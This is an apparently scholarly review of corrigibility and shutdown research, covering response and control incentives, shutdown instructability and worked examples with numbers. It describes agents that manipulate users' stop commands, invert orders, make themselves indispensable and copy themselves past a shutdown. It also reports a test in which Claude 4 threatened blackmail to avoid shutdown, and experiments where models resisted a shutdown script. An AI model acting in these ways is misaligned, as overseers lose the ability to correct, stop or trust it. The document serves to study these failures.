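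*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sums up the dispute as whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug, but the two positions are closer than this suggests. Milli and colleagues see selective disobedience as a long-term aim and want present systems to err towards obedience, because their models of people will be wrong. They propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how often it would have followed the first order on its own judgment. If the rate is low, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. Carey replies that a check that detects only some kinds of error leaves the agent unresponsive to commands when it has other kinds. His objection seems decisive for a stop command meant to handle errors nobody foresaw. It has less force for everyday instructions, where a misreading does little harm and the user can repeat the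 request.

### When the human knows less than the agent

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others: a shared goal, a rational human, one round and no penalty for asking. At the extremes, the results are as expected. If the agent's observations add nothing to the human's, always waiting for the human is optimal, even when the human's knowledge is incomplete. If the human's observations add nothing to the agent's, never waiting is optimal.

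The cases in between are less intuitive. In one example, a user wants to delete some files, and the agent has a piece of code that may suit the user's operating system. The user sees the system's version number, and the agent sees which type of code it has. All six combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and the value of running the code in each is as follows.

| System version | Type A code | Type B code |
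|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the agent always to ask and for the user to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the user can see the full number, the best arrangement is for the agent to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B, which the user refuses on version 1.0. The average value rises to 4/3. In this example, giving the user better information makes the agent defer less.

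The reason is that if the agent asks only about type B code, the user can infer the code's type from whether it asks. This is of little use to a user who can't distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, but one who can will know exactly when to refuse. If the agent kept asking every time, the better-informed user would have to decide without knowing the code type and could average only 7/6. The drawback of the optimal policy is that the agent sometimes runs type A code on version 1.1, which the user would have refused.

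Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the agent less information, and when they let it send the user a limited number of messages. In one family of examples, adding a single possible message makes an agent that always waited almost never wait. But if the agent can report everything it sees, always waiting is optimal again. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but their examples show that informing the human better doesn't necessarily make the agent defer more.

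An agent rewarded strongly enough for waiting itself, rather than for what it learns by waiting, will wait whatever it and the human know. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. He weights this term so heavily that no gain on the agent's other objectives could make up for losing it. In the file example, this secures the human's veto but lowers the payoff from 4/3 to 7/6.

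### How much one action can convey

Even a perfectly rational human may be unable to correct an agent that treats the human's actions as evidence. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with an example where a human and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. One block already stands on another, and it is the human's turn. If the human wants a low shape, the next block must go at the side. If they want a tall shape, one block must go at the side and one on top, in either order.

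The robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A human who wants the low shape will certainly place a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is less than 1/3. At b = 0.25, for example, it is 0.4, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. Placing a block on top would have been worse, since it makes the low shape impossible. The human has no move that leads to the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and making the human more rational doesn't raise it.

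The 1/3 here and the 0.9 in the running example come from the same rule. When the possible gains and losses are equal, an action or command can overturn the agent's prior only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against what it indicates. A user who wants to stop is nine times as likely to say "stop" as one who doesn't, so the command can overcome odds of up to nine to one. Someone who wants the low shape is only twice as likely to put a block at the side as someone who doesn't, so that action can overcome odds of up to two to one.

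Lazarski and Fisac's solution is for the robot to assume that the human is teaching it. A human who wants the tall shape and knows that the robot is watching will place a block on top, because the robot can't misread that. A block at the side therefore indicates the low shape, and the robot completes it regardless of its prior. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in a certain class of games.

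Other researchers have doubted that robots should interpret people this way, since people may not be trying to teach. Someone who wants the tall shape and casually places a block at the side would now get the low one. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot is still more responsive than before, and that the human can always get either shape by choosing the right action. This is a good trade for someone concerned with control, because the human can prevent the new error but could not prevent the old one.

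### An agent that does the opposite

An agent may do the opposite of what it is told because its users usually give the wrong command, but a reversed objective has the same effect even when commands are reliable. Suppose the signs of the utilities are reversed in the running example with a prior of 0.7, so that the agent scores −1 for continuing when the user wants it to, +1 for continuing when the user doesn't, and 0 for stopping. Every policy's score then changes sign: obeying scores −0.6, always continuing −0.4, always stopping 0, and doing the opposite of the command 0.2. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the command by doing the opposite.

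Without any intervention, this agent continues with probability 0.34. Under the stop command, do(H = 0), it continues with probability 1, so the command has a large effect in the wrong direction. The agent's diagram is the same as the obedient agent's, so no graphical test can distinguish them.

Carey's faulty agent also has a reversed sign, but it ignores orders instead of inverting them, because its error makes one action look best in every case. A user who discovers that an agent inverts orders can still stop it by saying "continue", as long as its policy stays fixed, but no command will stop an agent that always continues.

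### What an appropriate response would require

Someone who relies on a stop command needs the agent to follow it every time, not just occasionally: D_{H=0}(ε) = 0 for every background ε under every optimal policy. This requirement is called obedience, and it is one part of a stricter condition called shutdown instructability.

Obedience does not imply a response incentive either. At a prior of 0.05, the optimal agent in the running example always stops, so it obeys every stop command without responding to anything. A useful agent must also continue when told to, so an appropriate response in this example would be D = H in every background.

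That rule describes an agent that follows every order literally, and Milli and colleagues give a reason not to want one. A self-driving car should hand over control to its owner when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. Designers can add a variable for who gave the command and require obedience only to some people. If the exception is a fixed rule, the agent is still certain to obey everyone the exception doesn't cover. If the agent judges whether a speaker is competent, its obedience depends on its prior again. An agent that is sure of its course will tend to conclude that anyone who says "stop" has made a mistake.

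Carey's examples suggest a further requirement, that the agent follow commands even when its own model contains errors. A response incentive is defined for a single model, with one utility function and one prior. A designer who expects mistakes would need every optimal policy to obey across a set of models, including those with a sign-reversed utility function or an overconfident prior. An informational reason to obey cannot meet this requirement, because some of those models remove or reverse it, but a direct reason can if the objective's term for obedience is correct and outweighs the other terms.

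An agent that meets all these requirements may still do harm. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent that always waits for permission can have negative expected value if the person in charge approves harmful actions.

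## Responding to commands without a control incentive over them

An agent that obeys every stop command can still keep running if it can prevent people from giving one. Corrigibility therefore also concerns the agent's influence on commands, which Everitt and colleagues describe with a second concept, the control incentive. A variable has a control incentive if the agent's effect on it changes the agent's expected score.

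Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and scores a point for each click. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user, but it can also gain clicks by changing the user's opinions, which they don't want. For instance, emotional users may click more predictably, so posts that stir up strong emotions could bring more clicks later.

### Effects that pass through one variable

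Suppose the system shows either political or apolitical posts for a month. The user starts out moderate, and political posts polarise them. The probability that they click on a post depends on both the posts and their opinions:

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Political posts | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Apolitical posts leave the user moderate and score 0.5, while political posts polarise the user and score 0.7, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If the user saw the political posts but held the opinions they would have had after a month of apolitical ones, the score would be 0.4, so 0.3 of the 0.7 depends on the change in opinions.

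This mixed case is a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the utility when X has that value but the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. There is a control incentive on X, given the observations o, if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In their earlier wording, Carey and colleagues state explicitly that a single alternative decision d is enough and that o must be able to occur. In the example, X is the user's opinions and d is to show apolitical posts. The opinions have a control incentive because 0.4 differs from 0.7.

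Carey describes such variables as ones the agent can influence to increase its utility, but the formal definition is wider, because it requires only that the two sides differ. If moderate users clicked on political posts with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4, political posts would still be the best choice, at 0.7 against 0.5. Polarising the user would then reduce the system's clicks, but the user's opinions would still have a control incentive, since 0.9 differs from 0.7.

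### The test and some neighbouring concepts

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path D → … → X → … → U. Without such a path, U_{X_d} = U, because either no directed path leads from D to X, so X_d always equals X, or none leads from X to a utility node, so replacing X with X_d does not affect the utility. For diagrams with such a path, they constructed a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but setting X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

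Unlike the test for response incentives, this test needs no minimal reduction, because the whole path lies downstream of the decision and deleting arrows into the decision cannot break it. In the recommender's diagram, only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on such a path. The system cannot change the opinions the user held beforehand, although those opinions affect the clicks.

Those original opinions do have value of control, an older concept that applies when being able to set a variable would let the agent score more. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a chess player would gain if the opponent resigned immediately, so the resignation has value of control even if the player cannot bring it about.

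Intent concerns the agent's reason for choosing a policy. In one version that Carey considers, an agent intends to influence X if its policy would no longer outperform some alternative if X took the value it would have had under that alternative. With the numbers in the table, political posts drop to 0.4 without the change in opinions, below the 0.5 for apolitical posts, so the system intends the change. If moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.9, political posts still do better without the change, so the system does not intend it. Intent has the same path test as the control incentive, but Carey evaluates intent in a model of the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong.

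An impact incentive also covers side effects. It is present if every optimal policy makes X differ by more than some threshold from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not the difference contributes to the score. The graphical test requires X and a utility node both to lie downstream of the decision, but needs no path from X to the utility. (Carey's formal definition restricts X to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, since the decision could not affect them.)

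### Stating the requirement

A command that an agent can both influence and respond to has to come between two decisions. Let D₁ be the agent's early decision, H the command and D₂ its later decision, made after it sees H. The formal requirement is then that

- at D₂, the command has a response incentive;
- at D₁, the command has no control incentive.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) informally describes a corrigible agent as one that follows the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. The formal version replaces the judgement about what is inappropriate with a yes-or-no property of the objective and the environment.

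Carey uses a combination lock that opens at 9, 9 to show how a control incentive at one decision can depend on the agent's rule for another. The second dial has a control incentive if the agent sets the first dial to 9, because the second dial then determines whether the lock opens, but not if the agent sets the first dial to 8, because the lock then stays shut. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that are present under all optimal rules for the other decisions from those present under only some. Designers cannot choose which optimal policy training will produce, so for commands it seems safest to require that no optimal rule for D₂ give the agent a control incentive over H at D₁.

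We can use a diagram to prove that an agent has no control incentive over a command, but not that it has a response incentive on the command. The two requirements also tend to conflict, because an agent that responds to a command often gains a reason to influence it.

A response incentive and the absence of a control incentive together cover only part of the four criteria set out by Soares and colleagues. A response incentive makes the agent react to correction, but not necessarily by obeying. Without a control incentive over commands, the agent has nothing to gain by deceiving people about whether to stop it, but it may still gain by deceiving them about other things, such as how much of the task it has finished.

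The requirement does not cover the criteria on repairing safety measures and building only corrigible successors. An agent that gains nothing from changing which command arrives may have no reason to repair a broken stop button, and the requirement includes no condition on the other agents that an agent creates.

### Safe agents that do not meet it

An agent can be safe without meeting the requirement. For example, an agent that always stops does not meet it, but does no harm as long as stopping is harmless.

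A command may also work without the agent's cooperation. Suppose "stop" cuts the agent's power. D₂ has no effect after that command, so a policy of always choosing to continue loses nothing. The command therefore has no response incentive, even though the machine stops every time. The requirement that the agent have no control incentive over the command matters more in this case, because an agent that scores 1 while running and 0 when off gains by discouraging people from pressing the switch.

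Like an agent that sees the wish L directly, an agent that can work out what its user wants may not need the command. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever, given what the human knows, shutdown would be better for the human than letting it continue. They see it as a practical advantage that such agents do not need constant supervision.

A control incentive can also be benign. Suppose the agent in the running example can explain the task before the user gives a command, and that a user who has heard the explanation never gives the wrong command. At a prior of 0.7, an obedient agent has an expected utility of 0.7 if it explains the task and 0.6 if it does not. The explanation affects expected utility only through the command, so expected utility would fall to 0.6 if the command took the value it would have had without the explanation. The command therefore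 has a control incentive, but the user wants the agent to have this influence. A ban on control incentives excludes honest explanation along with manipulation, because the definition does not depend on how the agent changes the command or whether the new command is more accurate.

The agent with the power switch is more reassuring than the agent that infers wishes, because engineers can inspect the switch's mechanism. The agent that infers wishes depends on an accurate model of the user, and errors in that model are one of the things a stop command is supposed to guard against.

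### Unsafe agents that meet it

Meeting the requirement does not make an agent safe, because agents that obey and agents that always do the opposite of what they are told can both meet it.

An agent might score +1 at its later decision for doing what the command says and −1 for doing anything else. As long as both commands are possible, every optimal policy obeys, so the command has a response incentive. The agent scores 1 whichever command it gets, so it gains nothing by changing the command and has no control incentive over it. If the agent can also earn a bonus of 0.5 at its early decision, it takes the bonus in each of the following cases, and the requirement still holds.

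An agent can harm a firm by making itself indispensable, even if it obeys every command. Suppose the agent keeps the firm's accounts and earns a bonus by moving them into a format that only it can read. Stopping it used to cost the firm nothing, but now costs 5. Letting it continue is worth +1 to the firm with probability 0.3, −1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.1. Before the move, the firm would have stopped the agent in the two bad cases and averaged 0.3. After the move, the firm stops it only in the worst case, because losing 1 is better than losing 5. The firm's average is now 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.8, although it always gives the better command.

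The agent earns a bonus for speed by starting copies of itself on other machines. When the user says "stop", the agent stops, but the copies carry on with the task. The score for obedience counts only the agent's own decision.

*Influence as a side effect.* The agent earns the bonus for showing entertaining posts, which happen to make half of the users who would have said "stop" say "continue" instead. If 70% of users want the agent to continue and all users would otherwise give the right command, the average value to users falls from 0.7 to 0.55. The agent shows the posts for the bonus and would gain just as much if they had no effect on the commands, so it has an impact incentive over the commands but not a control incentive. Carey notes that recommender systems can change people's preferences in a similar way, because the videos that change them may be ones people would have clicked on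 anyway.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt took a different approach, which describes what the agent and the human do instead of what the agent has an incentive to do. Their model, the shutdown problem, contains a path

D₁ → … → H → … → D₂ → … → S → … → U.

Here U is the human's utility, which need not be the agent's objective, with 0 as a neutral level. S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, along with any subagents it has created. Separating S from D₂ allows for agents that choose to stop but cannot, and for commands that cut the power directly. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

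- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. A stop command always leads to shutdown.
- Vigilance: the human says "stop" whenever E[U | o_H] < E[U_{S=0} | o_H], where o_H is what the human knows. In other words, they say it whenever they would otherwise be worse off, on average, than if the agent shut down. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

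Each of the three unsafe agents fails one condition. The bookkeeper is not cautious, because stopping it causes a loss of 5. The agent with copies is not obedient, because S stays at 1. The entertaining agent does not ensure vigilance, because some users let it continue when they would be better off stopping it.

Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown instructable policy always has non-negative expected utility for the human. Their proof compares the policy with immediate shutdown. Whenever shutdown would be better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. In every other situation, letting the agent carry on is at least as good as shutdown. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

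The guarantee is modest, since an agent that does nothing can also achieve 0, and an agent can be beneficial without meeting the conditions. In the running example, the user is not vigilant in 3% of cases, where they say "continue" but want the task stopped, yet they still gain 0.6 on average.

A vigilant human may say "stop" more often than necessary, and someone who always says it is vigilant however little they know. Better information about what the agent will do lets the human remain vigilant with fewer unnecessary stops, so honest explanation counts in an agent's favour here. The agent that explains its task makes its user vigilant, although it has a control incentive over the command.

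The conditions come closer to Soares and colleagues' criteria than the incentive requirement does. For shutdown at least, obedience covers assistance with correction, a working connection from the command to the shutdown, and the shutdown of subagents. It only partly covers manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent cannot use threats, deception or silence to make people leave it running when they should stop it. But it can influence their moods, preferences or instructions on other matters if it does enough good to make up for this. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not have to stop it, because they would still be better off overall.

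Nayebi relies on the same theorem. His agent always waits for permission and is obedient, but his proof that it benefits the human also assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. Rewarding the agent for waiting cannot by itself make these assumptions true.

### When the user changes their mind

An agent that correctly infers its user's wishes can be as beneficial as one that obeys, but the two can differ when those wishes change. In Carey and Everitt's main example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to value the conversation or not. The user gains 1 if a conversation they value continues, loses 1 if a conversation they do not value continues, and gets 0 if the chatbot stops. The chatbot can manipulate the user into giving the opposite of the command they would otherwise give.

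One policy leaves the user alone and obeys, while another manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they say. Both are worth 0.5 because both continue the conversation exactly when the user values it.

Suppose the user now cares only about whether the chatbot obeys. They gain 1 if it continues after "continue", lose 1 if it continues after "stop", and still get 0 if it stops. The obedient policy is worth 0.5 as before, but the manipulative policy continues only after "stop" and is worth −0.5. The user would be better off shutting the chatbot down, but it ignores the command to stop.

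The alignment researcher Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction* as a reason for wanting corrigible systems: people should do no worse with the agent running than with it shut down, even if their goals were different. Carey and Everitt later proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that keeps them vigilant. This result does not depend on whether the policy is cautious. The bookkeeper does not obstruct the firm in this sense, because once it has moved the accounts, shutting it down would be worse than leaving it running.

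The theorem also explains why obedience is defined in terms of do(H = 0) instead of the commands people actually give. Guaranteeing benefit requires only the weaker condition that the agent obey every stop command that occurs. But an agent could meet this condition and still ignore "stop" in situations where the user currently never says it. If the user's goals changed so that they did say it there, the resulting harm could be arbitrarily large.

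In some circumstances, an agent can be shutdown aligned only by obeying the commands the human actually gives. Carey and Everitt proved this for cautious agents that do not always stop, whose later decision determines whether they shut down, and that are uncertain enough about what the human wants. This means roughly that whenever the human has said "stop" or may have failed to be vigilant, the agent cannot rule out that shutdown would be better. Such an agent has to let the human give an accurate command and then follow it. An agent can safely do without the command only if it has enough information to remove that doubt.

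### Testing incentives and testing behaviour

Designers can check a diagram for incentives before they build anything, but the result can depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and its utility is the reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from its action to its utility and can have a control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state is then a side effect. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, so a designer could meet an incentive requirement by redrawing the diagram.

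When the diagram admits a control incentive, experiments may not show whether it is present. Nobody can observe the same user both with and without the change in opinions, so estimating the difference requires further assumptions, for example about how opinions change over time.

Carey and Everitt count testability as an advantage of their behavioural definition, which can be applied without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises anything. This advantage is most convincing for obedience, because testers can issue stop commands at random moments and count how often the system shuts down, which estimates P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) directly. Observing only the commands that users choose to give would test the weaker condition.

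Even so, no number of tests can establish a probability of exactly 1. A system that ignores one stop command in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. Testers also have to know what counts as shutdown. For a simple machine, they can check that the power is off, but a system that has handed its work to other agents may go on affecting the world after it is switched off. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could also be dangerous.

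Vigilance and caution are much harder to test because both refer to the human's true utility. Designers who knew that utility function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for commands. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty and suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits to help people stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects to promote caution. Vigilance also depends on both the agent and the human, so a system that passes with an attentive expert may fail with a tired beginner.

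Behavioural tests are better at detecting disobedience than at detecting influence over commands. If the agent misleads a user into not saying "stop", the logs contain no ignored command. Incentive analysis is more useful for detecting this influence because it can identify a reason to mislead the user before the agent does so.

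## Why a responsive agent gains a reason to influence its commands

In a diagram with only one decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive. A response incentive on X requires a directed path from X to the decision D, and a control incentive on X requires a directed path from D through X to a utility node. Together these paths would form a cycle, X → … → D → … → X, which causal influence diagrams cannot contain.

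In the running example, the command comes before the only decision, so the agent has no control incentive over it under any objective. The agent therefore automatically meets the second half of the formal requirement, but we learn very little from this because the diagram leaves out everything the agent did before the command. An agent that had earlier frightened its user out of saying "stop" could have the same one-decision diagram as an agent that had not.

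Everitt and colleagues allow a whole policy to be drawn as one decision, but this has the opposite fault. The command is then downstream of that decision, so the diagram can show a control incentive over the command. It cannot show a response incentive, because the agent chooses its policy before any command arrives.

A series of commands, treated as a set, can have both incentives. If a user gives one command in the morning and another in the afternoon, an agent that acts at midday can respond to the first and influence the second. But neither command has both incentives at that decision.

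### An early and a later decision

Now let the agent make an early decision D₁, see the command H, and then make a later decision D₂. In the form of the test that Carey and colleagues gave, a response incentive on H at D₂ needs a directed path from H to something the agent observes at D₂, and another from D₂ to a utility node. In the simplest case this is H → D₂ → U. If the early decision can affect the command, there is also a path from D₁ to H, and the diagram contains

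D₁ → H → D₂ → U.

This path runs from a decision through the command to the utility, so it meets the test for a control incentive once we hold the rule for D₂ fixed. Any diagram that admits a response incentive on a command the agent can affect therefore also admits a control incentive over that command.

Removing any of the three arrows would break the path, but the response depends on two of them. Without H → D₂, the agent doesn't see the command. Without D₂ → U, its later decision makes no difference to its score. A tester can remove the third arrow, D₁ → H, by reading commands from a random list, but it is hard to remove in practice because people in a conversation base their instructions partly on what the agent has done and told them.

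The argument also applies to the causes of the command. If the agent can change what the user wants, the path D₁ → L → H → D₂ → U gives it a possible reason to do so. The agent could then get a "continue" command that the user sincerely means.

The derivation shows only that the diagram admits a control incentive. For example, an agent that scores +1 for obeying either command has a response incentive but no control incentive. Suppose instead that the agent scores a for obeying "continue", b for obeying "stop" and 0 for disobeying, where a and b are positive. As long as both commands are possible, every optimal policy obeys. If an early action has probability q of turning a "stop" into a "continue", it changes the expected score by q(a − b). The agent therefore lacks a control incentive only if a and b are exactly equal, and any small change that makes them unequal creates one while leaving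 the response incentive in place.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a similar result without causal diagrams, and Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose somebody will press a shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that probability to f or raise it to h. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will reliably lower the probability, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably raise it. For example, suppose g is 0.5, f is 0.1, and staying on is worth 0.01 more to the agent than shutting down. Lowering the probability gains the agent only 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, but a maximiser will still do it if it sacrifices nothing by doing so.

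Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the results of its actions towards the button, not about the actions themselves. Thorstad points out that some natural replies involve rejecting the last assumption. In a diagram, this adds an arrow D₁ → U, which could represent a penalty c for interfering with the button. With the probabilities above, the agent prevents the press only if 0.4 times the value of staying on exceeds c. The path through the command remains, so a large enough penalty outweighs the control incentive without removing it.

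Thorstad also describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. The distinction explains why the dog obeys but leaves open whether it would rather not be asked. A dog that always drops things on request may still learn to eat them where its owner can't see.

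### The chatbot's two optimal policies

Carey and Everitt's chatbot, which can manipulate its user into giving the opposite command, is a small model of the same structure. Its variables are:

- L, a fair coin: 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not.
- M, the early decision: 1 if the chatbot manipulates the user and 0 if it leaves them alone.
- H = M xor L, the command: the same as L if M = 0 and the opposite of L if M = 1.
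- O, the later decision, made after seeing H: 1 to continue and 0 to stop.
- S = O, which is 0 if the chatbot has shut down.
- U = S(2L − 1), the user's utility: +1 for a conversation the user values, −1 for one they don't, and 0 after shutdown.

Suppose the chatbot's objective is U itself. Its deterministic policies have these expected utilities:

| Rule for the later decision | Leave the user alone | Manipulate the user |
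|---|---|---|
| Obey the command | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Invert the command | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 |

A chatbot that manipulates the user and then obeys continues with exactly the users who want to leave, so it loses 1 unit of utility half the time. The two optimal policies are to leave the user alone and obey, or to manipulate the user and do the opposite of what the user commands. Both policies respond to the command, because changing H changes O.

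The early decision has a control incentive over the command under both policies. A chatbot that leaves the user alone and obeys would obey a false command if it received the one a manipulated user would have given. A chatbot that manipulates the user and inverts the command would invert a true command if it received the one an unmanipulated user would have given. In both cases, expected utility would fall from 1/2 to −1/2.

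The early decision has a reason to affect the command only because the later decision responds to it. As the last two rows of the table show, manipulation makes no difference to the score when the later decision ignores the command.

### When obedience makes manipulation pay

Carey and Everitt describe the chatbot as trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Giving a system with that objective a reason to obey can leave its users worse off.

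Suppose only 30% of users value the conversation, and the chatbot scores 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping. It scores highest by always continuing, whatever the command. The command therefore has no response incentive, and the chatbot gains nothing by manipulating anyone. The average utility for users is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

The designers now subtract 2 from the chatbot's score whenever it continues after "stop", so obeying becomes the best rule. An obedient chatbot scores 0.3 if it doesn't manipulate users, because 30% of them say "continue", and 0.7 if it does, because the 70% who want to stop now say "continue". The optimal chatbot therefore manipulates every user and obeys every command. It continues with exactly the people who wanted to stop, and average utility across all users falls to −0.7. If manipulation had been impossible, the same penalty would have raised average utility to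 0.3.

Thorstad recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. As with a switch that cuts the power, the shutdown did not need the model's cooperation, so the threat could keep the model on only by changing the supervisor's decision.

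Thorstad considers such evidence too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But they had been told to finish the list and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. This is consistent with the models having resisted because of what they believed their task was, though it can't show what they would do with a different task and more at stake.

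### Informing and manipulating

The control incentive is present under both of the original chatbot's optimal policies, so it cannot distinguish the policy that respects the user from the one that manipulates them. Its size cannot distinguish them either, because giving the command its other value lowers expected utility by exactly 1 in both cases. The incentive shows that the chatbot can affect the command and that the command affects its score. Both are true even when the chatbot leaves the user alone, since doing so is one way to get a useful command.

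The manipulative policy also satisfies vigilance, the condition that people say "stop" whenever they would otherwise be worse off. A chatbot that manipulates users and inverts their commands always stops when the user doesn't value the conversation, so no user needs to say "stop" to avoid a loss. The policy violates obedience, however, because it continues under do(H = 0), which sets the user's command to "stop".

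The two policies are no longer tied if manipulation is unreliable. Suppose it reverses the command only 90% of the time. Manipulating the user and inverting the command is then worth 0.9 × 1/2 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.4, which is 0.1 less than following an accurate command. A chatbot that shares the user's goal therefore has a reason to keep the command accurate. But if manipulation also brings the chatbot an unrelated benefit worth more than 0.1, it will manipulate the user and then work out what they wanted.

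Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the user is the best policy. A user wants one of three options, and manipulation makes them name the next one on the list, returning to the first after the third. An agent that expects this can find the right option by counting two places on from the one the user names. Its expected utility is above 2/3, while leaving the user alone and obeying gives exactly 2/3. But some users may be immune to the manipulation and name the option they want. With them, the decoding agent always chooses wrongly and gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. The obedient agent gets 2/3 with both kinds of user, whereas the manipulative agent does better only if its model of the user is right.

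One way to rule out manipulation is to forbid all influence on shutdown commands. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists these two prohibitions among the standard requirements and describes Carey and Everitt's requirement that the agent keep people informed enough to request shutdown when it would benefit them. Keeping people informed can conflict with the prohibition on trying to cause a button press, because the information may lead them to request shutdown.

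For example, suppose an obedient agent finds a flaw in its plan one time in ten. Continuing is worth 1 to the user if the plan has no flaw and −10 if it does, and stopping is worth 0. The user says "continue" unless the agent reports a flaw. If the agent never reports flaws, the user averages 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If it always reports them, the user says "stop" in those cases and averages 0.9, so the whole benefit comes from the agent's reports changing the user's command.

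Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests for a similar reason. He does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe, but he keeps the ban on preventing requests in those circumstances. This seems right for catastrophes, but in general, whether an agent causes or prevents a request is a poor guide to whether its influence is honest. An agent can prevent a mistaken "stop" by truthfully explaining what it is doing, or cause a needless one by frightening the user.

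### Commands that are never given

An agent that responds to its commands has a reason to control them, but if it controls them completely, it may no longer respond to them. The chatbot in the earlier example scores 1 for continuing and loses 2 if it continues after "stop". If it finds a stronger form of manipulation that makes every user say "continue", it can score 1 every time instead of 0.7, so every optimal policy uses this method.

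Such a policy's behavior after "stop" has no effect on its score, because nobody says "stop". Some optimal policies would ignore the command, so it no longer has a response incentive, which requires all of them to respond. A larger penalty doesn't help, because even a penalty of two million has no effect on the expected score if the event that triggers it has probability zero. Users average −0.4, as they did before the designers added the penalty.

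Only the first policy is obedient in the sense defined earlier, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, because only it stops if somebody forces the command to be "stop". Both policies meet the weaker condition of obeying every stop command that actually occurs, which Carey and Everitt write as P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, because no stop command occurs under either policy.

The response incentive returns if there is any chance, δ > 0, that "stop" gets through. Obeying scores 1 − δ and ignoring scores 1 − 2δ, so every optimal policy obeys. But the difference is only δ. If one user in a million still says "stop", a chatbot that ignores them loses a millionth of a point on average, and a training process that learns from samples may never encounter the case. Designers can keep δ higher by including stop commands that the agent cannot prevent. For one of the methods they analyse, Carey and Everitt have to assume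 that every command has a positive probability under every policy.

Somebody may later give a command that nobody gives now, so it matters how the agent would treat it. A user's goals may change, the manipulation may fail on a new user, or a technician may send the command without first talking to the chatbot.

### How much depends on the diagram

Some ways of removing the path D₁ → H → D₂ → U from the diagram make no real difference, so they don't show that the conflict is just a product of how we drew the agent. In a discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, one commenter notes that we can replace a node in the middle of a path with a single arrow and get the same predictions. If we do this to the command, H, the path becomes D₁ → D₂ → U, and the early decision can still have a control incentive over the later one.

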